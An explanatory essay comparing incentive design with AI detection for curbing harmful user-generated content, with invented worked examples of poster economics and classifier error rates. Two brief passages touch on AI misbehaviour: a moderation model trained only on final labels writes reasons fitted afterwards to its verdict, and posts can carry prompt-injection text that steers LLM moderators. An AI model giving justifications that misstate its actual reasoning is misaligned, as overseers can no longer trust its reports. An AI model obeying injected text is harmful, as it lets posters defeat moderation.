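# Incentive Design and AI Detection as Ways to Curb Harmful User-Generated Content

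## Two places to act on harmful posts

Social networks, video sites and forums publish the text, images, video, music and comments that their users upload, which the industry calls user-generated content. Some of it is harmful, which here means that it breaks the law or the platform's rules, or that it injures or deceives people. Platforms have mostly dealt with harmful posts through content moderation. They write rules, look for posts that break them, and remove, label or hide what they find. The search is split between human reviewers and classifiers, which are models that score how likely each post is to break a rule.

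Another approach is to change the incentives of the people who post. If people make harmful posts partly for the money or attention the platform gives them, changing those rewards should reduce the number of such posts submitted. The dispute between the two approaches predates generative AI, but generative AI has intensified it by letting users make convincing posts in minutes for almost nothing.

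### From production to payment

Take an invented case. A user makes a short video of a bridge collapse that never happened and posts it. Production costs the user some time, and perhaps a subscription to a video generator. On upload the platform receives the file and can scan it before anyone else sees it, or ask the user whether AI made it. A ranking system then decides whose feeds will carry the video and how high up. People watch it, argue under it and share it, and a few report it. Payment comes last: the platform sells advertising next to the video and, if the user belongs to its revenue-sharing scheme, passes on a cut. (Users outside any such scheme still collect followers, to whom they can sell something later.)

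Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, describes that path with a small economic model. A creator can make a post by hand at a cost c, generate one with AI at no cost, or stay out. Each like from a viewer brings in one unit of revenue, of which the platform keeps a share γ and the creator gets the rest. A post of a given type earns its creator (1 − γ)(p/q)^α, where p is the density of viewers who want that type, q is the density of posts that supply it, and α lies between 0 and 1. As more posts of one type appear, q rises and each earns less. But each still earns something, so once generation is free, no creator in the model does better by staying out. Chaimanowong is concerned with a glut of similar posts rather than with harm, and real posters do have some costs, but the same incentive would still apply to anyone who posts harmful material for the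 revenue.

Platforms can step in at almost any point on the path. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the public policy pages of 40 large platforms in spring 2025 and found explicit rules on AI-made content at 27 of them. At the production stage, 14 control what their own built-in AI tools will generate or how users may share it. After posting, 25 apply their existing content rules whether or not AI made the content, and 18 require or encourage disclosure or attach labels themselves. Six limit what AI-made content can earn. The survey covers written policies, which may differ from what platforms do. None of its six categories of action is a change to what the ranking system rewards, although some of the strongest claims for incentives concern ranking.

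Downstream detection means finding harmful or AI-made content after upload, usually with a classifier, and then removing, labelling or limiting it. Upstream incentive design means changing pay, reach, costs or penalties so that fewer people find harmful content worth producing. "Upstream" and "downstream" are relative to the poster's decision to make content, not to the stage at which the platform acts. Refusing to pay for a class of posts is therefore an upstream measure, even though payment comes after the post is published, because users who expect no money have less reason to make more of them. A platform can also combine the two by running a classifier and withholding pay from whatever it flags.

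### Harmful, AI-made, low-quality

A post can be harmful, AI-made or low-quality without being either of the other two. Arguments about "AI slop", the low-effort AI-made content that people post in bulk for views or pay, tend to treat these three properties as one.

A post can be harmful, AI-generated or low in quality without being either of the other two. A false report from a war can be harmful even if a person writes it well and without AI. In autumn 2023, false posts about the St Porphyrios Church in Gaza led church officials to declare the building untouched, as Ravi Iyer, a former Meta research manager, recounted in TIME. An air strike did hit the church several days later, so even a correct ruling on a post can become outdated within days. If a child generates a video of their father dancing wildly in his underwear, and he agreed to it, the video is AI-generated but neither harmful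 nor low in quality. A hurried clickbait list about cats, of the sort people typed long before generative AI, is only low in quality.

The dancing father example comes from *Why Slop Matters*, a 2025 paper by Kommers and colleagues. They define slop as content that is superficially competent, takes far less effort than the same work done without AI, and can be mass-produced. In *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026) reply that the example doesn't fit the definition, because the child makes the video as a joke for one person, whereas slop is supposed to lack any intent to communicate. They also point out that Kommers and colleagues never ask whether the father consented. Even this video is harmless only if he did, and nobody can check that from the file.

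"AI-made" is no better defined. Gao and colleagues found only nine platforms that define it or a related term, and the definitions disagree. TikTok counts anything that machine learning has generated or modified. Pixiv, a Japanese art site, counts only works in which AI carried out all or most of the production. A photograph with an AI-retouched sky therefore counts as AI-made on TikTok but not on Pixiv. These distinctions matter when choosing a tool. A moderation classifier estimates whether a post breaks a rule, while an AI-origin detector estimates whether AI made it. A platform that removed everything the detector flagged would delete the dancing father and leave up the false report from Gaza.

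### Where the framing comes from

In *Is content moderation a dead end?* (2021), the technology analyst Benedict Evans compared moderation with virus scanning. Microsoft had built Windows and Office to be so open that malware spread widely through them in the late 1990s, and it responded by closing interfaces and building extensive scanning systems. Facebook took a similar approach after 2016 and, by Evans's count, had more than 30,000 human moderators. But Evans argued that computers finally became safer because of a change in how software ran, rather than because of scanning. Applications moved into the browser and onto phones, where one app cannot watch another, and whole kinds of attack became impossible. He wondered whether social media could likewise remove the mechanics that abuse depends on, and noted that Instagram had no links and that Clubhouse, an audio chat app, had no replies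 or quotes.

Evans does not fully support the incentives approach. He disagreed "pretty strongly" with people who blame advertising or algorithmic feeds, and he conceded that if the underlying problem is human nature, one can only channel it. For example, thieves no longer rob payroll trucks because employers no longer pay in cash, but moving business software to the cloud created phishing.

Ravi Iyer came to a similar conclusion inside Facebook. He spent more than four years at its parent company, Meta, moving from the team responsible for the integrity of the news feed to the team that built it. He told Hendrix (2023), in *A Design Code for Big Tech*, that he joined the second team to attack problems "upstream from a design angle" rather than clean up downstream after other teams. By March 2023, when Jurecic, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2023) interviewed him for *Ravi Iyer on How to Improve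 Technology Through Design*, he was calling moderation a dead end. He means that it can't fully solve the problem, not that the work is worthless. His favourite comparison, which he takes from the journalist Maria Ressa, is to someone who scoops a glass of water out of a dirty stream, cleans it and pours it back.

Iyer blames ranking for harmful posts. Publishers and politicians complained to Facebook that they were producing divisive material because the algorithm favoured it. In a podcast discussion, he said the company was "effectively paying people with attention" (DiResta, Iyer and colleagues, 2025, *A World Without Caesars*). Facebook eventually removed some of the incentives that made political posts go viral, and Iyer reports measurable falls in bullying, misinformation and graphic content as a result in *Why Haidt and Schmidt's Proposed Social Media Reforms Are Insufficient*. He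 gives no figures there, and he took part in the efforts he describes, so he is well placed to know about them but also has an interest in how they are judged. When Meta cut its moderation back in January 2025, Iyer (2025) still called moderation essential for a limited set of harms in *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*.

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2021) argued in *Governing Online Speech* that enforcing any rule at the scale of online speech is a matter of probability. Mistakes are certain, so the question is how many to accept and of which kind. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) concluded that regulators should look at the choices platforms make "upstream of any individual case" rather than picture a court that hears posts one at a time. In *A Conversation with evelyn douek* (Hendrix, 2022), she gave the example of Facebook's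 early-pandemic ban on mask advertising, which also caught volunteers who were sewing masks. Appeals can restore a volunteer's post, but they cannot settle whether such a ban should err towards catching volunteers or letting counterfeits through.

Douek uses "upstream" more broadly than Iyer, to include how a platform sets up its classifiers as well as what its feed rewards. Her argument therefore supports better-run moderation at least as much as a shift to incentives. In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Klonick (2023) replied that scholars had described moderation as a system for two decades, and that decisions on individual posts are part of any such system rather than a distraction from it.

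Some critics doubt that a platform's design can be separated from its content. The question became urgent on 25 March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube, as reported in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. Techdirt's Mike Masnick asked readers to imagine Instagram with its endless scroll and notifications intact, but with every post a video of paint drying. He argued that nobody would get hooked, so the harm must lie in the posts. In Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*, Casey Newton imagined keeping the worst posts but making users tap for each new one and switching off autoplay and notifications. He expected that fewer people would come to harm. Neither has data for his prediction, but both predictions fit Newton's conclusion that harm at scale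 requires both harmful posts and a system that delivers them. On that view, a platform can act on the posts or on the delivery system.

Dave Willner, who wrote some of Facebook's earliest content policies and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI, thinks downstream moderation is about to get much better. In a March 2024 Harvard talk, transcribed by Prithvi Iyer (2024) in *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI*, he said the main difficulty had always been sorting posts consistently by the rules, not choosing the rules. He recalled twelve Facebook employees with a year's experience who, working separately, agreed only about 40% of the time on which child sexual abuse material to report. Classifiers trained on such decisions reproduced their inconsistency, and each rule change required thousands of new examples. A large language model can instead read the written rule and apply it. Willner said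 that within a week or two of getting access to GPT-4, he and a couple of engineers had it agreeing with his own decisions more than 90% of the time.

Willner now sells this through Zentropi, which he co-founded. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's classifier, also called CoPE, is trained to interpret a policy and not just memorise one. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) says that CoPE labels content as accurately as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, answers in under a fifth of a second on a single consumer graphics card, and applies a new rule as soon as someone edits the policy document. He acknowledges that it may not handle a standard like "this feels creepy" and that its performance across languages is hard to confirm.

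In his 2024 talk, Willner attributed bad moderation to inability and played down greed and indifference. But in his 2026 article, he wrote that for clear-cut harms, such as sexualised images of real people made without their consent, the tools exist and platforms that fail to act have chosen not to. If he is right about the tools, the remaining question is what platforms want, which also matters to advocates of incentives.

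### The case for incentives and the objections to it

Assembled from these writers, the case for putting incentives first has four premises.

1. Cheap production weakens removal. A poster who spent almost nothing on a post loses almost nothing when it comes down, and can, as Iyer wrote in TIME, simply try again, perhaps from a new account.
2. Classifiers err at scale. This is Douek's point about probability: even a low rate of error, over the number of posts a large platform handles, comes to a great many wrong decisions in both directions.
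3. Posters adapt. Iyer quotes an internal Facebook document which warned that as enforcement matured, "problematic actors pivot toward these gaps", meaning the leading questions, personal stories and derision that no rule covers. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) makes a related argument about AI-made posts: detection alone leaves creators with their reasons for hiding the use of AI.
4. Platforms can change the rewards. Facebook did so for political posts, on Iyer's account, and Chaimanowong's model includes a pay scheme that draws out more human-made work without any AI-origin detector.

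Some of the premises depend on one another. If a classifier caught every harmful post before anyone saw it, a thousand free uploads would earn nothing, just as one would. If it missed 5% of them, viewers would be shown fifty of the thousand. The claim about cheap production therefore depends on the claim about errors, and Willner's better classifiers, if they work as he says, weaken both. The fourth premise is independent of the others, because changing the rewards could still work worse than detection even if detection misses as many harmful posts as its critics believe.

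One objection is that most incentive measures also need a detector. A platform that refuses to pay for AI-made or harmful posts must first identify them, and when its classifier is wrong, it pays or refuses to pay the wrong people. The six platforms in Gao and colleagues' survey that limit earnings from AI-made content all face this problem. A few measures avoid it, such as a cap on how many strangers one account may message in a day, but such a cap also restricts harmless users.

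Money also explains only part of the harm. One motive Iyer lists for inflammatory wartime posts is the wish to help one's own side, and people with that wish will post for free. Reducing their reach might still discourage them even if reducing their pay would not, so the strength of this objection depends on which reward the platform changes.

Changing incentives may mean asking platforms to give up rewards they profit from. In *Addictive Platform Design*, Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026) model competing platforms that each gain by amplifying harmful content, because it raises engagement and some users don't take into account how it affects them. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) ran design workshops with 33 moderation practitioners and found a structural mismatch between corporate incentives and the public interest. Iyer is more hopeful. He cites a study in which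 70% of Facebook users had seen content they wanted to see less of, and he thinks divisive feeds drive people to other sites, which would give a platform a commercial reason to change what it rewards.

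## What a poster gains and risks

The first premise, that cheap production weakens removal, is a claim about one person's arithmetic, and a standard model from economics can check it. Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and money. Offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else, on this account, but their costs and benefits differ. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

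EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment in money terms, p is the chance of conviction, and U converts money into satisfaction. For an offender who is indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − p·f, the income minus the average punishment. Becker used the model to ask "how many offenses should be permitted", given what it costs to catch people. Douek's question about moderation errors is a close relative.

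Posts need one adjustment. When a platform removes a post, it cuts off the post's remaining income as well as imposing any penalty. So for a poster who is indifferent to risk:

Expected gain = r·v·(1 − p(1 − q)) − c − p·L

Here v is the number of views the post would get if it stayed up and r is the pay per view, so r·v is the full pay. The platform detects the post with probability p, and q is the share of the views that arrive before removal. The cost of making the post, including the poster's time, is c. L is whatever else the poster loses if caught, such as the account or future pay. This is still Becker's formula, with r·v − c as the income and r·v(1 − q) + L as the punishment.

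### An invented post

In a made-up example, a harmful post would earn $10 if it stayed up. The platform catches 30% of such posts (p = 0.3), but a fifth of a caught post's views arrive before removal (q = 0.2). Each catch costs the poster a further $1 (L = $1). The poster can therefore expect $7.60 in pay and 30 cents in penalties, so a post that costs $8 to make loses 70 cents on average. If AI cuts that cost to 10 cents, the poster gains $7.20 on average.

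Catching more posts doesn't solve this. Setting the gain to zero and solving for p gives the detection rate at which posting stops paying:

p* = (r·v − c) / (r·v(1 − q) + L)

p* is 0.22 for the $8 post and 1.1 for the ten-cent post. A detection rate cannot exceed 1, so no detection rate will deter the person behind the ten-cent post unless the other terms change.

| What the platform does about the ten-cent post | Gain at p = 0.3 | Break-even p |
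|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | $7.20 | 1.10 |
| Removes every detected post before anyone sees it (q = 0) | $6.60 | 0.90 |
| Raises the loss L to $10 | $4.50 | 0.55 |
| Raises the cost of posting to $5 | $2.30 | 0.56 |
| Cuts pay to $1 | $0.36 | 0.50 |
| Cuts pay to $1 and raises L to $10 | −$2.34 | 0.08 |

Faster removal lowers q, account bans raise L, payout rules lower r, and friction (an upload fee, a waiting period, an identity check) raises c. Faster removal has the least effect here, since even with instant removal the platform would have to catch nine posts in ten.

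A flat pay cut gives the lowest break-even rate of any single change, but it drives out careful work before cheap work. Suppose a harmless creator also spends $8 on a post and earns $10. The cut turns a $2 gain into a $7 loss, while the ten-cent poster, at 30% detection, still gains an average of 36 cents. Raising L is better targeted, provided the platform seldom flags harmless posts. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, a $10 penalty reduces the harmless creator's expected gain from $2 to $1.82. The two measures also reinforce each other. With both in place, catching one harmful post in twelve would make the ten-cent post unprofitable.

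So the premise holds in the model, provided pay is high relative to L. It concerns only deterrence, though, and removal that deters nobody can still reduce views. Catching 30% of posts after a fifth of their views prevents 24% of the views, unless the poster makes up the difference with more uploads, which they can afford at ten cents each.

Cheap harmful posts also existed before generative AI. 404 Media (2026) recalls that for a decade people shared the same three clips from the war game Arma 3 whenever a new conflict began. Reposting a clip costs nothing. AI has made new, specific posts cheap, such as one showing a named city under attack this morning, and the model's fall from $8 to ten cents applies only to such posts.

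### What platforms pay, and for what

The model assumes that pay attracts posters. The best-documented case is Facebook's bonus programme. Koebler (2024), in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, describes a Hindi-language tutorial in which Gyan Abhishek shows viewers a page of AI-made images. He says that one of them, a skeletal old man covered in insects, got 700 likes within a few hours and must have earned $100, because Facebook pays $100 per 1,000 likes. (At that rate, 700 likes would earn $70.) He also advises targeting Americans, since advertisers pay more to reach them.

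Average payouts are far smaller than the earnings claimed by people who teach others to make money online, who have a reason to exaggerate. Facebook paid nearly $3 billion to about 16.2 million accounts in 2025, or about $185 each, according to figures from Australia's ABC News Verify reported in eMarketer's *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules*. X said it paid more than $45 million to more than 150,000 creators in the first seven months of revenue sharing, or about $300 each (Nairametrics, 2024). The trade site PPC Land put TikTok's older Creator Fund at two to four cents per 1,000 views, or $2 to $4 for a video with 100,000 views.

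At such rates, a video that costs ten cents to make is worthwhile, but one that costs $8 is not. Low pay per view, available to anyone with enough views, favours whoever can produce most cheaply. Posters seem to have worked this out. Gizmodo's summary of a 404 Media investigation describes people in Pakistan, India, Vietnam, Thailand and Indonesia who post dozens of AI images a day across as many accounts as they can run, hoping that Facebook will invite one of the accounts into its bonus programme. PPC Land adds that platform pay is substantial by local standards in many of these places. In Becker's terms, other uses of their time pay less, so a smaller r·v is enough to attract them.

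Facebook's money isn't the only reward, though. DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, studied pages whose owners seemed to want "profit or clout, not ideology", and payout rules don't affect the value of clout.

A Philippine case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a poster is after platform payments or some other gain. The Facebook page PH News Now opened on 21 April 2026. Within two weeks it was posting videos in which an AI-made news anchor promised parents up to 10,000 pesos per schoolchild. Docot (2026), in *Truth, a casualty in Meta's content monetization program*, counted more than 1.5 million views for six clips, each uploaded twice, and concluded that the page was after revenue. He gives no earnings for the page. At TikTok's old rate, 1.5 million views would have brought between $30 and $60.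 But the anchor also told parents to register through an online form, and the names and details of thousands of parents may have been worth more to the page's owner than Meta's payments.

Elsewhere the link between payouts and false posts is more direct. Indicator, which covers online deception, reports that Meta's Content Monetization programme pays Christopher Blair, one of the longest-running hoaxers on American Facebook. In early 2025, as Meta was revamping its bonuses, Nieman Lab carried ProPublica's finding that 95 pages regularly posted made-up headlines. The pages had more than 7.7 million followers combined. Meta removed 81 of the pages after a review.

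404 Media reported that during the 2026 war with Iran, an X account eligible for payouts posted an AI-made video of missiles landing near the Dome of the Rock. Nikita Bier, X's head of product at the time, said that one person in Pakistan was running 31 hacked accounts, renamed as variations on "Iran War Monitor", to collect revenue-sharing money from AI war clips. Metodo Viral relayed this claim, which rests on X's word. Techpoint Africa's *Nigerian creators are turning to rage-bait to cash in on X* links a wave of engagement farming to X's revenue-sharing programme.

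The Global Disinformation Index's *Monetisation of Harmful Content in the German Online Ecosystem* (2026) estimated that a single producer of harmful content in German could make up to €15,000 a month across several channels, and that harmful X accounts made thousands of euros a week, with surges around geopolitical events. These estimates come from outside the companies, and the 29 X profiles were chosen because they were already profiting from such material.

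### Does the pay cause the posts?

These cases all show paid accounts posting slop or falsehoods, but not what the same people would have posted without the pay. Counts of monetised accounts have the same weakness. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 1* (2025) found that about 76% of eligible low-credibility YouTube channels earned money from the platform, compared with 79% of high-credibility ones. On Facebook the figures were about 20% and 60%. Facebook therefore seems to have withheld pay from unreliable accounts more than YouTube did, but these figures don't measure how many accounts exist because of the money.

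X's revenue-sharing programme should make a good test because it began at a known time, in mid-2023. *Impact of Financial Incentives on the Spread of Disinformation*, a case study from the West African journalism centre CJID, sets out to investigate and track the programme's role in spreading disinformation, an effect its abstract describes as unexplored. The abstract gives no sample, method or result, so the study can't yet count as evidence for or against the premise.

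Any study of that kind runs into the other things that changed at X. Elon Musk took over in October 2022, and *Declining information quality under new platform governance* (2025) found a subtle fall in the quality of information on the platform after that date, months before anyone received a payout. Then pay and reach arrived together. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that the code X released in 2023 multiplied the ranking scores of paying subscribers by four for viewers who followed them and by two for viewers who didn't, with smaller boosts for creators eligible to sell subscriptions. The revenue-sharing scheme drew on the same subscribers. A researcher who saw false posts from those accounts spread further after mid-2023 could not say whether money had drawn out more of them or the algorithm had shown them to more people. (The explicit boosts are gone or inactive in the 2025 release,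 although the ranking model still takes subscriber status as an input.)

A cleaner design would compare accounts just above and just below the threshold for payment. That requires payment records, and Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) says that no platform shared them, despite requests under the EU's Digital Services Act.

The nearest thing to a measured effect of paying posters comes from the Chinese microblogging platform Weibo, which began paying users who write notes correcting misleading posts. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) compared the next 90 days with a forecast of what would have happened without the money. Active contributors averaged 37.7 against a forecast of 22.1, a gain of 71% (90% credible interval 35% to 118%). The number of notes also rose. Their quality, on a five-point scale, matched the forecast almost exactly, and engagement per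 note fell below it. Writing a correction is more work than generating an image, so if anything pay should draw out slop more easily, but that is a guess from a related case with a few dozen contributors.

### How much a poster has to lose

In the invented example, raising L from $1 to $10 halved the detection rate needed to deter. The same trade-off leads to an extreme policy in Becker's model. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch almost none of them and punish those few enormously, because a low chance of being caught (p) with a high penalty (f) deters as well as a high p with a low f, and requires less spending on police. A platform that could do this would have little need for good classifiers.

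A banned poster can open another account. The University of Cambridge runs an index of prices for fake-account verifications on more than 500 platforms. Vendors rent out temporary phone numbers that receive the text message needed to open an account. Min (2025), in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds*, reports prices as low as 8 cents, and The Jerusalem Post reports a typical price below 30 cents. "The costs are absolutely trivial," Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post.

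A new account doesn't qualify for payment right away, however. TikTok required 100,000 views in the previous 30 days as of August 2026, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), and Techpoint Africa reports that X requires millions of impressions from verified users. Someone who loses an account in good standing has to meet the threshold again, which should make L much larger than 30 cents, by an amount that depends on the cost of a post. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it takes fifty unpaid posts to qualify. Rebuilding costs the $8 poster $400, so a detection rate of half a per cent is enough to deter them. It costs the ten-cent poster $5.30, including the phone number, so deterring them takes a detection rate of 74%. Cheap production thus weakens removal in a second way, by making a banned account cheap to replace. A threshold in views is harder to meet than one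 in posts, because a poster can't simply produce an audience, but PH News Now found one within weeks, and whoever hacked the 31 accounts on X didn't have to wait for one.

Platforms also choose to make L small. What to Fix's *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026) looked at 290 Facebook pages that Raskrinkavanje, a Bosnian fact-checker working with Meta, had fact-checked at least ten times between 2020 and 2025. Fifty-one had been in a Facebook payment programme. Some received as many as 30 "false" ratings before Meta suspended their pay. Of the pages that lost their pay, 84% got it back. Meta lifted more than half of the restrictions within a month, some after two days. It also invited nine repeat offenders into its newer invitation-only programme, including one with 464 fact-checks.

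Judging by the average Facebook payout, a month without pay costs an account about $15. If the penalty comes after the thirtieth false post, that is 50 cents a post, less than the $1 in the invented example. Pages that spread hoaxes may well earn more than the average, and they would then lose more.

The study relies on one fact-checker's ratings, its percentages for suspended pages cover at most 51 pages, and Meta may have cancelled some ratings for reasons outsiders can't see. One finding also complicates the case for incentives. The other 239 pages, 82% of the sample, have no record of payment from Facebook, yet each had drawn ten or more fact-checks. Their operators may have earned money from advertising on their own websites, or they may not have been motivated by money.

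Higher pay can raise L. Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026) guarantees three months of pay to creators with large followings on other platforms, at $1,000 a month for 100,000 followers and $3,000 a month for more than a million. The follower requirement excludes a poster with forty throwaway accounts, and the creators who meet it have a good deal to lose from a ban.

### Hits and misjudged odds

In the model, posters know p, but few real posters do. A beginner who learns from a tutorial sees the pages that succeeded and none that Facebook deleted, so they will probably underestimate p and overestimate v. Experience corrects this, at least for people who upload dozens of posts a day, if enforcement is regular enough to learn from. Facebook's enforcement was not. What to Fix found no consistent relation between the number of false ratings and the restrictions that followed. In that situation,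 making the official penalty harsher does little, because posters can't tell when it would apply to them.

Becker noted that judges commonly believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and showed that in his model this implies offenders enjoy risk. For posts, even someone indifferent to risk should care more about the odds of detection than about the size of the penalty, as long as the penalty is small, because detection also takes away the poster's pay. In the invented example, a 10% rise in the detection probability p raises the expected punishment by 10%, while a 10% rise in the penalty L raises it by about 1%.

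Most posts get hardly any views and a few get millions, so people who post in bulk don't expect every upload to make money. The formula allows for this because v can be an average, but an average doesn't show which posts the platform needs to catch. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a poster uploads 1,000 images at ten cents each, for $100, and 999 earn nothing while one earns $300. At $8 an image, the batch would cost $8,000 and lose money. If the platform catches 30% of all the images, again after a fifth of their views, and each catch costs the poster $1, the poster loses $172 on average, mostly because of penalties on images that earned nothing. If the platform only notices images that take off, with the same 30% chance of catching them, the poster makes about $128 on average. The platform would have to catch the successful image about 83% of the time to make the batch unprofitable.

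That rate is high, but it applies to far fewer posts. A platform has the capacity to look closely at the one image in a thousand that spreads, if it looks early, but it often looks late. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 16 channels YouTube shut down in its 2026 campaign against AI slop had 4.7 billion views by then. Those channels had already received nearly all the views they would ever get, so their q was close to 1.

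Data from X give a rough estimate of p for hits. In October 2023 Musk announced that posts corrected by a Community Note, a correction that users write and vote on, would earn nothing. That month the media watchdog NewsGuard checked 250 of the most popular posts promoting false claims about the Israel–Hamas war and found that 32% carried a note, according to an AFP report republished by CEDMO. If a bulk poster's one hit faced that rate and the other numbers stayed the same, the poster would still clear about $123.

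## How a classifier decides and how its errors are counted

The detection rate p was a single number in the poster's arithmetic, but on a real platform it results from a series of automatic and human steps. The platform can raise p by flagging more posts, but it then also flags more harmless ones. Because harmful posts are rare, these wrong flags increase faster than most people would guess.

### From upload to appeal

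The check that takes the least computing compares a new file with known ones. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes the method in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022). A program computes a short fingerprint, or hash, from the file and looks for it in a database of hashes from files that people have already judged illegal or harmful. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash also finds files that look nearly the same, so someone has to decide how similar two files must be to count as a match, and some matches can be wrong. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* lists several shared databases for child sexual abuse material, one for terrorist content and one for intimate image abuse, but none for fraudulent advertisements, for example.

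Matching can't find a post that nobody has seen before, such as a newly generated video. It is also poor at distinguishing small edits that change a post's meaning from those that don't. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a misleading public-health image, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a third version in which two changed words make the headline true. A person can easily tell that the first two mean the same thing and the third doesn't.

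Platforms rely on classifier scores for new posts. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to train a classifier. Policy staff write guidelines, annotators label posts by them, and engineers train a model on the labels. Labels are slow to produce. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that policy staff at Meta first label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who add a few hundred more each week. When the policy changes, relabelling the old examples is often impractical, so the classifier keeps enforcing parts of the old policy.

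Willner's alternative, a large language model that reads the policy, needs far fewer labels. Liu and colleagues give such a model an instruction, the policy, the post and facts about the account, such as its follower count and recent posts. The model writes out its reasoning, then answers true or false for each part of the policy. The researchers use the probability it assigns to "violation" as the score.

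In a talk transcribed by Prithvi Iyer, Willner said he values the written reasoning because a policy writer who disagrees with it can reword the policy. The Meta experiments give some reason for caution. When the researchers rewarded a model only for the correct final label, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and were increasingly justifications fitted to the label. Results improved when the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning. But they point out that moderation has no "safety compiler" equivalent to the compiler that checks a programmer's code.

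A classifier's decisions also depend on how its policy is worded. Palla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, sort 2,115 requests for playlists on a music platform into categories such as hate and self-harm. The model was about 79% accurate both with a version of the policy that had altered punctuation and with a more concise version, but it decided some requests differently. A user could therefore lose a post because of a small edit to a document they have never seen. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) adds the risk of prompt injection, in which a post contains text written to steer the model, and concludes that a policy in a prompt is not stable enough on its own.

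A classifier's score has no effect until someone sets a threshold and chooses the action it triggers. At Meta, a separate enforcement system uses the model's prediction to decide whether to delete a post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. A platform can set a high threshold for acting automatically and a lower one for human review. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) proposes using human precision as the floor for automated decisions, so that they are wrong no more often than human ones, and catching as many harmful posts as that floor allows.

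Human reviewers get the uncertain cases. Meta orders their queue by how severe the harm could be, how fast people are sharing the post and how likely the post is to break a rule. Platforms use the reviewers' decisions to train the classifier further and to check it. In the system that *QUEST* (2021) simulates, a program periodically sends reviewers posts for these checks, based on each post's type, views so far and score. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, language models have replaced half of Meta's human review requests.

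The last step is the appeal. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that often the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is through more AI. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that platforms in the EU must tell users why they removed or restricted a post and publish the error rates of their automated moderation. An error rate can mean several things.

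### A million posts

Suppose users upload a million posts, of which 1,000 are harmful. The classifier flags 90% of the harmful posts and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Five measures come out of this table:

- Prevalence is the share of posts that are harmful: 1,000 of 1,000,000, or 0.1%.
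- Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags: 900 of 1,000, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags: 9,990 of 999,000, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful: 900 of 10,890, or 8.3%.
- Accuracy is the share of all posts that it sorts correctly: 989,910 of 1,000,000, or 99%.

If one post in a thousand is harmful, a classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong about eleven of every twelve posts it flags, while a program that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate. Accuracy is nearly useless for rare harms because it mostly reflects how the classifier handles harmless posts.

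Precision is low because there are 999 harmless posts for every harmful one, so a small share of them outweighs nearly all of the harmful posts. With π for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate,

Precision = π·r / (π·r + (1 − π)·f)

To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the platform can make only 100 wrong flags alongside its 900 correct ones. That is 100 out of 999,000, a false positive rate of about 0.01%, or a hundredth of the rate in the table.

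A prevalence near 0.1% is realistic for some harms. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimated that violating nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of the year. The table counts posts instead of views. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that the company counts views because one violating post may get a million views and another none, and it wants to measure what people saw. The share of views can differ widely from the share of posts if harmful posts spread unusually well or the platform removes them unusually fast.

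The same classifier would have far higher precision if its target were common. If 30% of a million uploads were AI-made, an AI-origin detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would correctly flag 270,000 of them and wrongly flag 7,000 human posts, for a precision of 97%. A platform can therefore learn little from a vendor's false positive rate unless it knows how common the target is among its own uploads.

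The choice of denominator can also make an error rate sound small. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. In the invented example, cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave 999 wrong removals, which is also just under 0.1% of the million posts. But only 900 removals would be correct, so more than half of all removals would be mistakes. Meta also publishes its precision, which is the better figure for judging how often its removals are mistaken.

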